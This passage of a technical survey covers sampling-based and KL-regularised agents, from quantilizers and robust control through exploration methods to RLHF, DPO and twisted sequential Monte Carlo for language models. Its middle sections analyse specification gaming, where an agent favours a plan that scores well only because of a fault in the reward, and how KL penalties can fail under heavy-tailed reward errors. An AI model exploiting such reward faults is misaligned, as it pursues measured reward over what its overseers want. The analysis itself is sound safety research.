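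Risky's losing outcome has a reward of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so a designer would have to change the rewards before using this theorem. The entropy of the dynamics is also hard to estimate unless it is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine add that their set of disturbances differs from those in most work on robust control, and that the policies may not be robust in the usual sense.

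Their simulations support the general idea. In one task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and they moved the hole to the worst position they could find within a given distance. Standard and entropy-seeking policies both succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the entropy-seeking policy still worked, and beyond that neither did. In a puck-pushing task, only the policy with the largest entropy weight coped when the puck was suddenly moved a long way. Adding noise to a standard policy worked less well. In a navigation task, the noise got the agent around a new obstacle but also sent it into high-cost areas, which the entropy-seeking policy avoided by acting less randomly near them.

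Whether this justifies sampling depends on how disturbances arise. Suppose an agent can use ten equally good routes and one of them is blocked. If the blocked route is random, an agent that always takes the same route and one that picks a route at random both get through 90% of the time. If an adversary blocks the route that the agent uses most, the first agent never gets through, while the second still does 90% of the time. Randomising helps against an opponent that knows the agent's habits but not its next move. An expected utility maximiser with probabilities for the possible disturbances would take whichever route was best on average.

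(An agent that does not know its environment may also act randomly in order to explore, although it could instead seek out the information deliberately.)

### Quantilizers and hidden costs

A designer may also want an agent to sample because the reward could be wrong. The highest-scoring plan may score well only because the reward omits some harm the plan causes. Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called the *quantilizer*, which ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which might represent what a person would do. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most 10 times the expected harm of following the base distribution.

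A q-quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution. If the hidden cost c(a) is never negative, each term in the expected cost therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/q, so E_quantilizer(c) ≤ E_base(c)/q.

The reward-weighted distribution multiplies each base probability by exp(βR)/Z instead, and this factor can be enormous. Suppose the base distribution gives equal probability to 1,000 plans. 900 of them have a reward of 0, and 99 have a reward of 1. The last has a measured reward of 20 because of a fault in the reward function, and it actually causes harm of 1,000:

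| Method | Probability of the faulty plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.01 | 10 |
| Reward-weighted, β = 1 | 0.999998 | 1,000 |
| Highest measured reward | 1 | 1,000 |

Sampling by itself gives no protection here, because the exponential puts almost all the probability on the faulty plan. Limiting the rewards to a range of width W would help, because the reward-weighted distribution could then not multiply any probability by more than exp(βW). Capping the faulty plan's reward at 1 would lower its probability to 0.0023 and the expected harm to 2.3. But the agent would then choose a plan with a true reward of 1 only 23% of the time, compared with 99% for the quantilizer.

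Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's result as a guarantee on true performance. If the base distribution has an expected hidden loss of at most k, a q-quantilizer's true performance is at least its average measured reward minus k/q. For a suitable q, no other strategy has a better guarantee. *When to use quantilization* explains that randomness matters because an adversary can put all the hidden loss on one action if the agent always takes it. With 1,000 equally likely plans and an average loss of 1, one plan could have a loss of 1,000. Agents that maximise a sum of reward and similarity to the base distribution but settle on one action have the same weakness.

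The guarantee assumes that the unmeasured part of the reward has an upper limit. Carey shows that if it has only a lower limit, either imitating the base distribution or maximising the measured reward gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If it has neither limit, only imitation gives any guarantee. MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that uses a 0.1-quantilizer separately for each of three decisions can make a harmful sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as probable as it is under the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole policies would keep the factor at 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequential problems under an assumption about how harm arises, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

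Carey's experiments used three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, the agent was supposed to make a figure hop forward, but its measured reward was how far the figure leaned. In all three tasks, the quantilizers, which learned from recorded human play, did better than agents that maximised the measured reward. On the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, while those with larger q did only slightly better. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including on the only task to which the guarantee applied.

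Quantilization is also a defence against the worst case. An agent that had probabilities for the possible errors in its reward could instead correct each plan's expected reward and choose the plan with the highest corrected value.

### When a small divergence buys unlimited reward

A penalty on KL divergence limits how far an agent departs from its default policy on average, but not how much more probable any one outcome becomes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the penalty can fail for this reason. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the default policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average measured reward and an arbitrarily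 small KL divergence from the default.

To build one, the agent makes rewards above some threshold t slightly more likely. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t by default | New chance | Rise in average measured reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.0003 |
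| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

If the error is independent of the true value, this agent gains no true value, because it selects outcomes only for their error. The average of exp(βU) is infinite for every positive β, so Z is also infinite and no reward-weighted distribution exists.

The outcome is much better when both parts of the reward have light tails and are independent. If V and X are each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, weighting by exp(βU) raises the average of each by β, so half of the measured improvement is real. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the weight on the KL penalty, 1/β, approaches zero.

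Replacing the penalty with a threshold does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent samples only from outcomes with a measured reward above t. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average true value returns to its default level as t rises. A quantilizer over whole trajectories samples in this way, so making q very small would remove the benefit of quantilizing. Its bound on hidden cost still holds for a fixed q.

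These results show that harmful policies exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Their practical relevance also depends on the tails of actual rewards. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, neural networks that score text for training language models, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not search all possible texts, so rarer and more extreme errors may exist.

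A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed, but imposing a bound can introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent would ignore very large gains and losses if its designer clipped them. Light tails are also not enough if the error depends on the true value. In one of their examples, the true value V is normally distributed, and a normally distributed error X occurs only when V is between −1 and 1. Outcomes with a very high measured reward then almost always come from this range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true value as 0, although the calculation appears to give 1. In either case, the average stops rising as the threshold for measured reward increases.

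### Nine copies of Safe

The choice of prior causes problems even when the reward is correct. For example, nine identical buttons could replace Safe, each paying 2 for certain, with a default policy that picks each of the ten actions equally often. At β = 1, each button has a weight of exp(2) = 7.39 and Risky has a weight of exp(1.2) = 3.32. The probability of Risky falls from 31% to 3.32 / (9 × 7.39 + 3.32) = 4.8%, although the agent has the same prospects available as before. With one Safe button and nine copies of Risky, it would take Risky 80% of the time.

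A maximiser takes Safe in all three cases. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes Safe when there are two actions or nine copies of Safe, but takes Risky 80% of the time when there are nine copies of Risky.

The designer could give the nine buttons a combined prior probability of one half, which restores the 31%. But the designer must first recognise that the buttons are effectively the same action. Two routes that differ by a few centimetres are nearly the same, and the list of actions does not specify how to group them.

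If the KL divergence measures real effort, the result makes more sense. An agent that searches by pressing buttons at random will find Safe sooner when nine buttons lead to it. The number of copies can therefore help predict what an agent with limited time will do. An agent that already knows what each button does has no reason to change how often it takes Risky because of the copies.

### Does a sampling agent have a utility function?

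A utility function over outcomes cannot explain why the agent samples. If an agent prefers Safe to Risky, the independence axiom requires it to prefer Safe to any mixture of the two. An expected utility maximiser that is indifferent between Safe and Risky could take Safe 69% of the time, but it would have no reason to prefer that proportion to any other.

The utility function could instead include the agent's own action probabilities, so that taking action a and receiving reward R has value R − (1/β) log(π(a)/p(a)), where p(a) is the default probability. The average of this value is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, which is what the sampling agent maximises. At β = 1, Safe and Risky are each worth 1.68 on average to an agent that takes Safe 69% of the time. If the agent always took Safe, the value of Safe would fall to 1.31.

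On this view the agent chooses among policies and takes the best one without randomising. Expected utility theory can accommodate this if the description of an outcome includes how the agent chose it. But describing outcomes this way can rationalise any behaviour, since an observer can always assign the highest utility to whatever policy the agent follows. The explanation is informative only if there is separate evidence for the penalty. If the penalty represents measurable time or energy, the agent has a utility function over reward and effort.

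In *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, Braun, Ortega and colleagues say that probabilistic choice of this kind "cannot be formalized by classic decision theory". They define the utility of an event as α log P, where P is the probability that the agent brings it about and α is a positive constant. For the original two actions with α = 1, Safe's utility is log(0.69/0.31) = 0.8 higher than Risky's, which is also the difference in their expected rewards.

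This utility behaves differently from those in ordinary decision theory. "Safe or Risky" has a higher utility than either action alone because it is more probable, whereas its Jeffrey desirability would lie between those of the two actions. The utility also depends on the prior. With nine copies of Safe, the utility of pressing a Safe button, no matter which, exceeds that of Risky by 3.0, the original 0.8 plus log 9. An observer who saw only that the agent took Safe 95% of the time could not tell whether it valued Safe much more than Risky or had a default policy that strongly favoured Safe.

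## Agents that do not know their environment

The 0.3 chance that Risky pays can describe two situations. The machine running the gamble may draw a new result for every play and pay 4 with probability 0.3. Or it may come from a batch in which three machines in ten always pay 4 and the rest never pay, and the agent does not know which type it has. The difference does not matter for a single play, because Risky has an expected reward of 1.2 either way and Safe is better.

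Over ten plays, the best strategy depends on whether the machine draws a new result each time or has a fixed type. If it draws a new result each time, the agent should always take Safe, for a total of 20. If its type is fixed, the agent should try Risky once and then repeat whichever action is better. The agent then earns 40 with probability 0.3 and 18 otherwise, for an average of 24.6. With a fixed type, trying Risky first is worthwhile whenever there are at least three plays.

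Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from chance, and the second kind *epistemic*, meaning it comes from ignorance. An agent can reduce its ignorance by acting, so the value of an action depends partly on what the agent will learn from it.

### Is it a posterior over optimal actions?

In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that the framework in Levine's tutorial ignores epistemic uncertainty. Its terms "optimality" and "posteriors" suggest that an action's probability under the inferred policy is the agent's probability that the action is best. But algorithms built on the framework replace each unknown reward with its average under the agent's current beliefs, and then exponentiate. The result can be very different from the probability that an action is best.

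Their example has N actions. One pays 1. Another pays either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the agent can find out which by trying it once. All the others pay 0.999. With ten actions and β = 1, the probabilities are:

| Action | Expected reward | Probability that it is best | Probability under the inferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.107 |
| Pays +2 or −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.039 |
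| The eight that pay 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.854 in total |

The inferred policy assigns 85% of its probability to actions that cannot be the best. Raising β to 10 makes this worse, because the agent then tries the unknown action only about five times in a million.

The usual measure of this failure is *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. For the even prior, O'Donoghue and colleagues report these averages:

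| Method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | grows with the number of actions |

A *Bayes-optimal* agent maximises expected total reward under its beliefs, taking into account what it will learn. Here it tries the unknown action at once if there are more than three plays. It loses nothing if the action gives a reward of +2. If the reward is −2, it loses 3 compared with taking the reward of 1, and never tries the action again. The average loss is 1.5.

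*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and does what would be best there. On each play, the agent tries the unknown action with probability one half until it learns that action's reward. If the reward is −2, trying the action yields 3 less than the known action, whose reward is 1. If the reward is +2, the agent takes the known action once on average before trying the unknown one, and so loses 1. The average loss over the two cases is 2.

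*Soft Q-learning* applies Levine's backup with fixed dynamics to estimates learned from experience. It needs about N × exp(β) plays, on average, to try the unknown action, so its regret is lowest as β approaches zero, and even then it grows in proportion to N. With 100 actions, an agent that picked at random until it tried the unknown action, and then always took the best action, would have an average regret of about 51.

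Sampling has a clear purpose in Thompson's method, which it lacked when the agent knew the odds. The agent randomises among actions that might be best and stops once it knows which one is. Soft Q-learning randomises according to differences in expected reward, even when there is nothing to learn.

O'Donoghue and colleagues criticise the interpretation and the way these algorithms explore. They accept that the algorithms are often easy to implement and can work extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty.

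### DeepSea

The agent can learn about the unknown action in one trial, but in many tasks an agent has to make a series of moves before it learns anything. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this with DeepSea, a grid of N by N cells. The agent starts at the top left and falls one row per step, moving either left with no penalty or right with a small one. The only large reward is at the bottom right, so the agent has to move right at every step to find it.

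On a grid of size N, an agent that moves at random finds the reward about once in 2ᴺ attempts, or once in a thousand for size 10 and once in a million for size 20. The small penalties also discourage moves to the right. Soft Q-learning's learning time grew steeply with grid size, while Thompson sampling and K-learning still worked on large grids. The same pattern held when small neural networks replaced tables of values and an ensemble of 20 networks represented the agent's beliefs.

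Soft Q-learning also did poorly on some simple tasks with many actions in a wider benchmark. O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute this to the temperature, which they had tuned for DeepSea and which caused too many random actions on other tasks. The approximate version of Thompson sampling did better than both other methods when the reward scale varied, because it has no temperature to tune.

### K-learning

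K-learning changes the order of two operations. Soft Q-learning averages an action's value over the agent's beliefs and then takes the exponential. K-learning takes the exponential first:

- Soft Q-learning: probability of a ∝ exp(β × E[Q(a)])
- K-learning: probability of a ∝ E[exp(β × Q(a))]

Here Q(a) is the expected return of action a in a given environment if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and the average E runs over the environments the agent considers possible. With ten actions, the probability of trying the unknown action is:

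| β | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.000005 | 0.999 |

Averaging exponentials also made the planner optimistic about luck when it conditioned on success. K-learning applies this optimism only to ignorance, because Q(a) already averages over chance. At β = 1, it takes Risky 31% of the time if the machine draws a new result for every play. If the machine has an unknown fixed type, it takes Risky 70% of the time on the first play, but one loss corrects the optimism by lowering that probability to 12%. The optimism would still be a mistake if the agent had only one play, because it could not use what it learned.

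The average of exponentials is hard to compute in long tasks, so K-learning uses an upper bound. The bound adds a bonus of σ²β/(2n) to the expected reward of an action that the agent has tried n times in a given state. The constant σ reflects how uncertain the rewards and dynamics are. K-learning also sets β by a rule instead of leaving it to the designer. For a single decision, it uses the β that minimises (1/β) log Σ E[exp(βQ(a))], summed over the actions. This quantity is always at least as large as the expected value of the best action. Once the agent knows every reward, β goes to infinity and the agent always takes the best action.

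O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the gap between K-learning's value and the expected value of the best action bounds KL(P||π), where P is the true posterior over optimal actions and π is the policy. This divergence is infinite if the policy gives no probability to an action that might be optimal, so K-learning has to give every such action some probability. Minimising KL(π||P) instead, as is usual in variational inference, could leave one with zero probability.

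### Which states would an optimal policy visit?

Even the true probability that an action is best can be a poor basis for choosing actions in a task with several steps. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of L states. At each state the agent can leave with zero reward or move right for a tiny negative reward. The last state gives a reward of +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which.

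Moving right is best at every state if the reward at the end is +1, and leaving is best if it is −1. An agent that picks each action with the probability that the action is best therefore leaves half the time at every state, and needs on the order of 2ᴸ attempts to reach the end. Its behaviour is inconsistent, because moving right several times and then leaving is not optimal in any environment it believes possible.

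Tarbouriech and colleagues replace this probability with the posterior probability that an optimal policy would *visit* a given state and take a given action there. If the agent has already moved right, that move could have been optimal only in the environment with +1 at the end, so the agent keeps going. It reaches the end after two attempts on average. Thompson sampling does equally well, provided that the agent keeps the same sampled environment for a whole attempt. On average, Thompson sampling visits each state and takes each action there with a frequency equal to this posterior probability.

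The exact probability is usually too hard to compute. Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate it with a method called VAPOR, which chooses visit probabilities λ(s, a) to maximise

Σ λ(s, a) × [expected reward + σ(s, a) √(−2 log λ(s, a))]

where σ(s, a) measures the agent's uncertainty about the average reward for action a in state s. The probabilities must be ones that some policy could produce. If σ is zero everywhere, this is the linear program for maximising expected reward. Otherwise, the square root gives a bonus to uncertain actions, which is larger the less often the agent plans to take them.

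In the problem with one unknown action, σ is 2 for that action and zero for the rest. VAPOR then tries the unknown action 44% of the time, regardless of how many actions give a reward of 0.999. K-learning uses a single β for all actions, so it gives some probability to the 0.999 actions even though they are never optimal.

VAPOR learned DeepSea faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. Tarbouriech and colleagues also tested a simplified version with neural networks on 57 Atari games. It needed about half as many frames to match the best performance of a standard agent, and about two-thirds as many to match that agent's best performance with an ordinary entropy bonus. The proofs of low regret assume that the agent's prior is correct and that its beliefs about different states are independent, neither of which is guaranteed in Atari.

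### Expected free energy

Active inference, Friston's theory, gives information a value of its own. It scores a plan by its *expected free energy*, G, which the agent tries to make as low as possible. In one common form, with the sign reversed,

−G = E[log p̃(o)] + E[KL(q(s|o)||q(s))]

The first term is the average log-probability of the plan's observations o under a preferred distribution p̃, which increases with reward. The second is the expected *information gain*, the average distance between the agent's belief about a hidden state s before an observation, q(s), and its belief afterwards, q(s|o).

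Suppose again that the agent can give up 0.1 of reward to look before choosing, this time inside the machine of unknown type. Learning the type is worth 0.611 nats, the entropy of a 30% chance. If p̃ is proportional to exp(reward), the scores of the four fixed plans, leaving out a constant, are:

| Plan | Average reward | Information gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.0 | 0 | 2.000 |
| Look, then Safe | 1.9 | 0.611 | 2.511 |
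| Risky | 1.2 | 0.611 | 1.811 |
| Look, then Risky | 1.1 | 0.611 | 1.711 |

The agent looks, and it earns 2.5 on average if it then replans. An agent using marginal MAP, which compares the same fixed plans without an information term, would not look. An agent using Thompson sampling would also not look, because looking is not the best action on either type of machine.

The result depends on how the designer scales reward. Looking raises the agent's average reward by 0.6 before subtracting any penalty for looking. But if p̃ is proportional to exp(βR) with β = 0.1, the agent would accept a penalty of up to 6.11 to look. With β = 10, it would accept only 0.06, so it would not look if the penalty were 0.1.

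The information term also distinguishes ignorance from chance only if s is a lasting fact, such as the machine's type. If the machine draws a new result for every play and the designer treats each result as the hidden state, playing Risky still gains 0.611 nats, although the agent learns nothing it can use later. When the agent observes the whole state, expected free energy is the KL divergence from the preferred distribution, which includes the same bonus for unpredictable outcomes.

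### A prior over observations or a success variable

In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) attribute the information term to how each framework encodes value. Control as inference, their name for Levine's approach, keeps an accurate model of the world and adds a success variable. Active inference alters the agent's model instead of adding a variable, so that the agent expects to observe what it prefers.

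To see why this matters, take the average under q of log p̃(o, s) − log q(s), where p̃ is a model that contains the agent's preferences:

1. Active inference puts the preferences in a prior over observations, so p̃(o, s) = p̃(o) × p(s|o). The average becomes E[log p̃(o)] + E[log(p(s|o)/q(s))]. If the agent's inferences are accurate, the second term is the information gain.
2. Suppose the preferences are in the likelihood instead, so p̃(o, s) = p̃(o|s) × p(s). The average becomes E[log p̃(o|s)] − KL(q(s)||p(s)), which contains no information gain.
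3. A success variable is a likelihood of this kind, with p(success|s, a) = exp(βr) in place of p̃(o|s). Holding the dynamics fixed makes the KL divergence zero and leaves the expected reward.

Millidge and colleagues conclude that active inference leads to directed exploration, while agents using control as inference explore only by acting randomly. When these agents see only part of the state, they also prefer states that give predictable observations.

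The information term appears because the average subtracts log q(s), the agent's belief before the observation. If it subtracted log q(s|o), the belief after the observation, the information gain would vanish and only the preferences would remain. So inference about the future does not by itself produce the information term. Millidge and colleagues note that other objectives are compatible with active inference.

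### Deriving expected free energy from variational inference

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to give expected free energy a firmer basis. In April 2025, in the first version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues proved that an agent can minimise expected free energy by ordinary variational inference if its model contains three extra factors, which they call *epistemic priors*:

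- Each plan receives a weight that grows with the entropy of the states it leads to.
- Each state receives a weight that falls with the entropy of the observations it produces, which penalises *ambiguity*.
- Each pair of state and observation receives a weight that grows with how much it would change the agent's beliefs about unknown parameters, which rewards *novelty*.

The agent then minimises its average expected free energy plus a *complexity* term, the KL divergence of its beliefs from the original model. The 2025 paper had no simulations and described its results as conceptual.

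The theorem shows that the calculation is possible, but it is not an independent reason to value information. In the 2026 version, Nuijten and colleagues explain that they constructed the factors to produce expected free energy, not to express intuitive preferences. The factors also depend on the distribution the agent is solving for, so they are not beliefs it holds in advance. The agent has to find a solution that is consistent with its own priors, and in the paper's tests the optimisation reliably found one.

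One of these tests was a T-shaped maze where a cue shows which arm holds the reward. In 200 attempts, the planner with epistemic priors always visited the cue and chose the arm with the reward. Two planners without these priors never visited the cue and chose the correct arm about half the time. In the Reactivity Maze, the planner with epistemic priors always reached the correct goal. Standard planning with expected free energy, which compares fixed plans, reached it in 61% of attempts, and a method that models how its beliefs will change reached it in 94%. In DoorKey, the success rate was 89% with or without the priors.

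In November 2025, Nuijten and Lukashchuk rewrote the priors as entropy terms added to the usual variational objective. They hoped this would make large problems easier, but ran no experiments. Their correction penalised ambiguity by including H(y|x, θ), the uncertainty about an observation y given the state x and the parameters θ. The correction in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) is 2H(y|x, θ) − H(y|x). This equals H(y|x, θ) minus the expected information gain about θ, so only the later formula rewards novelty.

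In that paper, Nuijten and colleagues also show that a planner needs both the epistemic terms and the planning entropy of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. They tested the combination in three small grid worlds, with 1,000 attempts in each. In Frozen Lake, the agent can switch its sensors to a more accurate mode. In RockSample, it can check whether each of three rocks is good before deciding whether to sample it, and it can also leave for a fixed reward. In Wumpus World, it can scan to get clearer signs of nearby hazards for one step.

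| Planner | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and state entropy | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier scheme, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In RockSample, only the full planner checked rocks. The others went straight to the exit, because sampling an unchecked rock loses reward on average. The earlier scheme did well in Frozen Lake because the accurate mode lasts, so the agent can reach states with less ambiguous observations. But a check in RockSample gives a single reading, and only the novelty term assigns value to it. The method has no guarantee of convergence, and Nuijten and colleagues had to adjust one of its settings by hand for each environment.

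### Does information need a separate term?

In RockSample and Wumpus World, the planners that ignored information kept their beliefs about the hidden layout fixed while planning, so a check could never change what they planned to do next and had no value to them. In the T-shaped maze, the planners that ignored information could not represent the rule "go left if the cue points left". The experiments show that an information term helps planners with these limitations, but none of the experiments includes a planner that maximises expected reward while anticipating how its beliefs will change.

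Such a planner needs no separate term. The Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown action because this raises its expected total reward. When the machine's type is unknown, the agent compares the policy "look, then take whichever action is better", which earns 2.5, with Safe, which earns 2. It would give up as much as 0.6 in reward to look, whatever the scale of the rewards, but would give up no reward for information that could not change its actions.

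The main reason for a separate term is computational. A planner that anticipates its own learning has to consider every sequence of actions and observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, direct approximations can also fail exponentially badly if they use less computation than the problem requires. K-learning's bonus and the information gain in expected free energy are substitutes that need less computation. K-learning's bonus responds only to uncertainty about the value of actions, whereas the information gain responds to uncertainty about any hidden variable in the model.

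Suppose a sealed box contains a fair coin that does not affect any reward, and opening the box gives a reward of −0.5. A Bayes-optimal agent leaves it closed, and K-learning adds no bonus for opening it. An agent that minimises expected free energy with β = 1 opens it if its model includes the coin, because the information gain of 0.693 exceeds the 0.5 penalty.

That choice is still consistent with expected utility theory if outcomes include the agent's later beliefs. The expected information gain equals the entropy of the agent's present belief minus the average entropy of its belief after the observation. An agent whose utility is its reward minus the entropy of its final belief would therefore open the box because it prefers to be certain.

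## Language models trained toward a reward-weighted distribution

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. As a Markov decision process, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. These dynamics are deterministic, so all the randomness in a finished answer comes from sampling the tokens. Within a text, conditioning on success therefore gives the same policy as control with fixed dynamics, as it does for the robot at the junction.

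Developers begin with a *reference model*, π₀, which has already learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to score answers from these comparisons. In mathematics or programming, an automatic checker can supply the reward instead. Training then looks for the model π that maximises

E_π(R) − (1/β) KL(π||π₀)

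where the averages run over complete answers y to a prompt x. (Many papers on language models use β for the weight on the KL penalty, which is 1/β here.) By the identity for log Z, the optimum is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(βR(x, y)) / Z(x)

The best possible score is (1/β) log Z, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes that any other model falls short of it by (1/β) KL(π||π\*).

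Suppose the reference model gives a good answer, with a reward of 1, 10% of the time and a bad answer, with a reward of 0, 90% of the time:

| β | Weight of good answer | Weight of bad answer | Z | Probability of good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.9 | 1.000 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.739 | 0.9 | 1.639 | 45% |
| 10 | 2,202.6 | 0.9 | 2,203.5 | 99.96% |

At β = 2, the optimum scores 0.247. A model that always gave the good answer would score 1 − (log 10)/2 = −0.15, which is worse than the reference model's 0.1.

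### Updating a prior or maximising reward

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that training a language model by RL with a KL penalty is a way of updating beliefs. Without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. If one story had the highest reward, the model would write it every time it was asked for a story. They call this *distribution collapse*, and point out that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward function. Researchers had already seen less fluent and more repetitive text after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

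With the penalty, the reference model acts as a prior and exp(βR) as the evidence. If R is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, then π\* is the reference model conditioned on writing something inoffensive. This view lets a developer choose a target distribution separately from the method for approximating it. To rule out swearing, for example, a developer can give weight 0 to texts that contain a curse and weight 1 to the rest, then either train a model towards that target or discard drafts that contain a curse.

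Korbak and colleagues also conclude that RLHF succeeds because it has a target distribution. Maximising reward without one leads to collapse, while methods that approach a target distribution without maximising any reward work about as well as RLHF. This comparison shows that reward maximisation is unnecessary, but RLHF can still be described that way, because it maximises expected reward once the reward includes the KL penalty.

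The Bayesian reading is also less literal for human preferences than for offensiveness. Reward models usually follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). If the rewards differ by 1, people prefer the higher-reward answer 73% of the time. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, π\* gives the higher-reward one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.995% of the time at β = 10. Setting β = 10 is equivalent to counting one judgement as ten independent pieces of evidence, which Bayes' rule does not justify.

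Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings. They also don't explain a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula for π\* does produce this relationship if rewards are normally distributed under the reference model. If their standard deviation is s, the average reward rises by βs² and the KL divergence is β²s²/2, so the rise equals s√(2KL). But this derivation compares optima at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues followed models through training.

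Training may also stop before it reaches any optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. In the evidence it cites, the penalty increased the measured reward at a given distance but not the true reward.

### Cancelling Z between two answers

A prompt has far too many possible answers for a developer to compute Z(x). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on human comparisons without it:

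1. Solving the formula for π\* for the reward gives R(x, y) = (1/β) [log(π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + log Z(x)].
2. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), so it cancels.
3. Let m be the log-ratio log(π/π₀) for the answer people preferred, minus the log-ratio for the other answer. The model in training then implies a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−m/β)) for that preference.
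4. Training minimises the average of −log of this probability over the recorded comparisons.

In the example at β = 2, the log-ratios under π\* are 1.506 for the good answer and −0.494 for the bad one. Their difference is 2, and dividing by β recovers the reward difference of 1. This calculation does not use Z. The method needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers from the model during training. Each update is larger when the model ranks a pair wrongly, and without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

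Cancelling Z discards log Z(x), which measures the model's prospects on prompt x. Adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves all comparisons within a prompt unchanged, so the method cannot determine whether those prospects are better on one prompt than on another.

The method can also overshoot the optimum. If the good answer wins every recorded comparison, the loss keeps falling as m grows, because unanimous comparisons imply an infinite reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model. A model that can fit the data freely then approaches 100% good answers even at β = 2, where the optimum for a reward difference of 1 is 45%.

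### Estimating Z while writing

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and sample from π\* at run time. Rejection sampling may discard many complete answers, and an ordinary particle method gets little guidance because a text usually receives its reward only at the end. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, add a learned *twist function*, ψ, that scores unfinished text. Its ideal value is the average of exp(βR) over the reference model's possible completions, which is the text's desirability in Todorov's sense.

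The algorithm has six steps:

1. Start with K copies of the prompt. Set ψ to 1 for the empty answer and the running estimate of Z to 1.
2. Extend each copy by one token from a proposal q, which may be the reference model.
3. Give each copy the weight [π₀(token)/q(token)] × [ψ(new text)/ψ(old text)]. At the last token, use exp(βR) in place of ψ(new text).
4. Multiply the running estimate of Z by the average of the K weights.
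5. If the answers are unfinished, resample the copies and return to step 2.
6. Otherwise, draw one finished answer in proportion to the final weights.

Suppose the reference model begins half its answers with "Since" and half with "Maybe". The good answer follows "Since" 20% of the time and never follows "Maybe", so the model gives it 10% of the time overall. At β = 2, the ideal twists are 0.2 × 7.389 + 0.8 = 2.278 for "Since" and 1 for "Maybe". If two of four copies begin with each word, the average weight is 1.639, which is the correct value of Z. Resampling then favours "Since" by 2.278 to 1, before any copy has received a reward.

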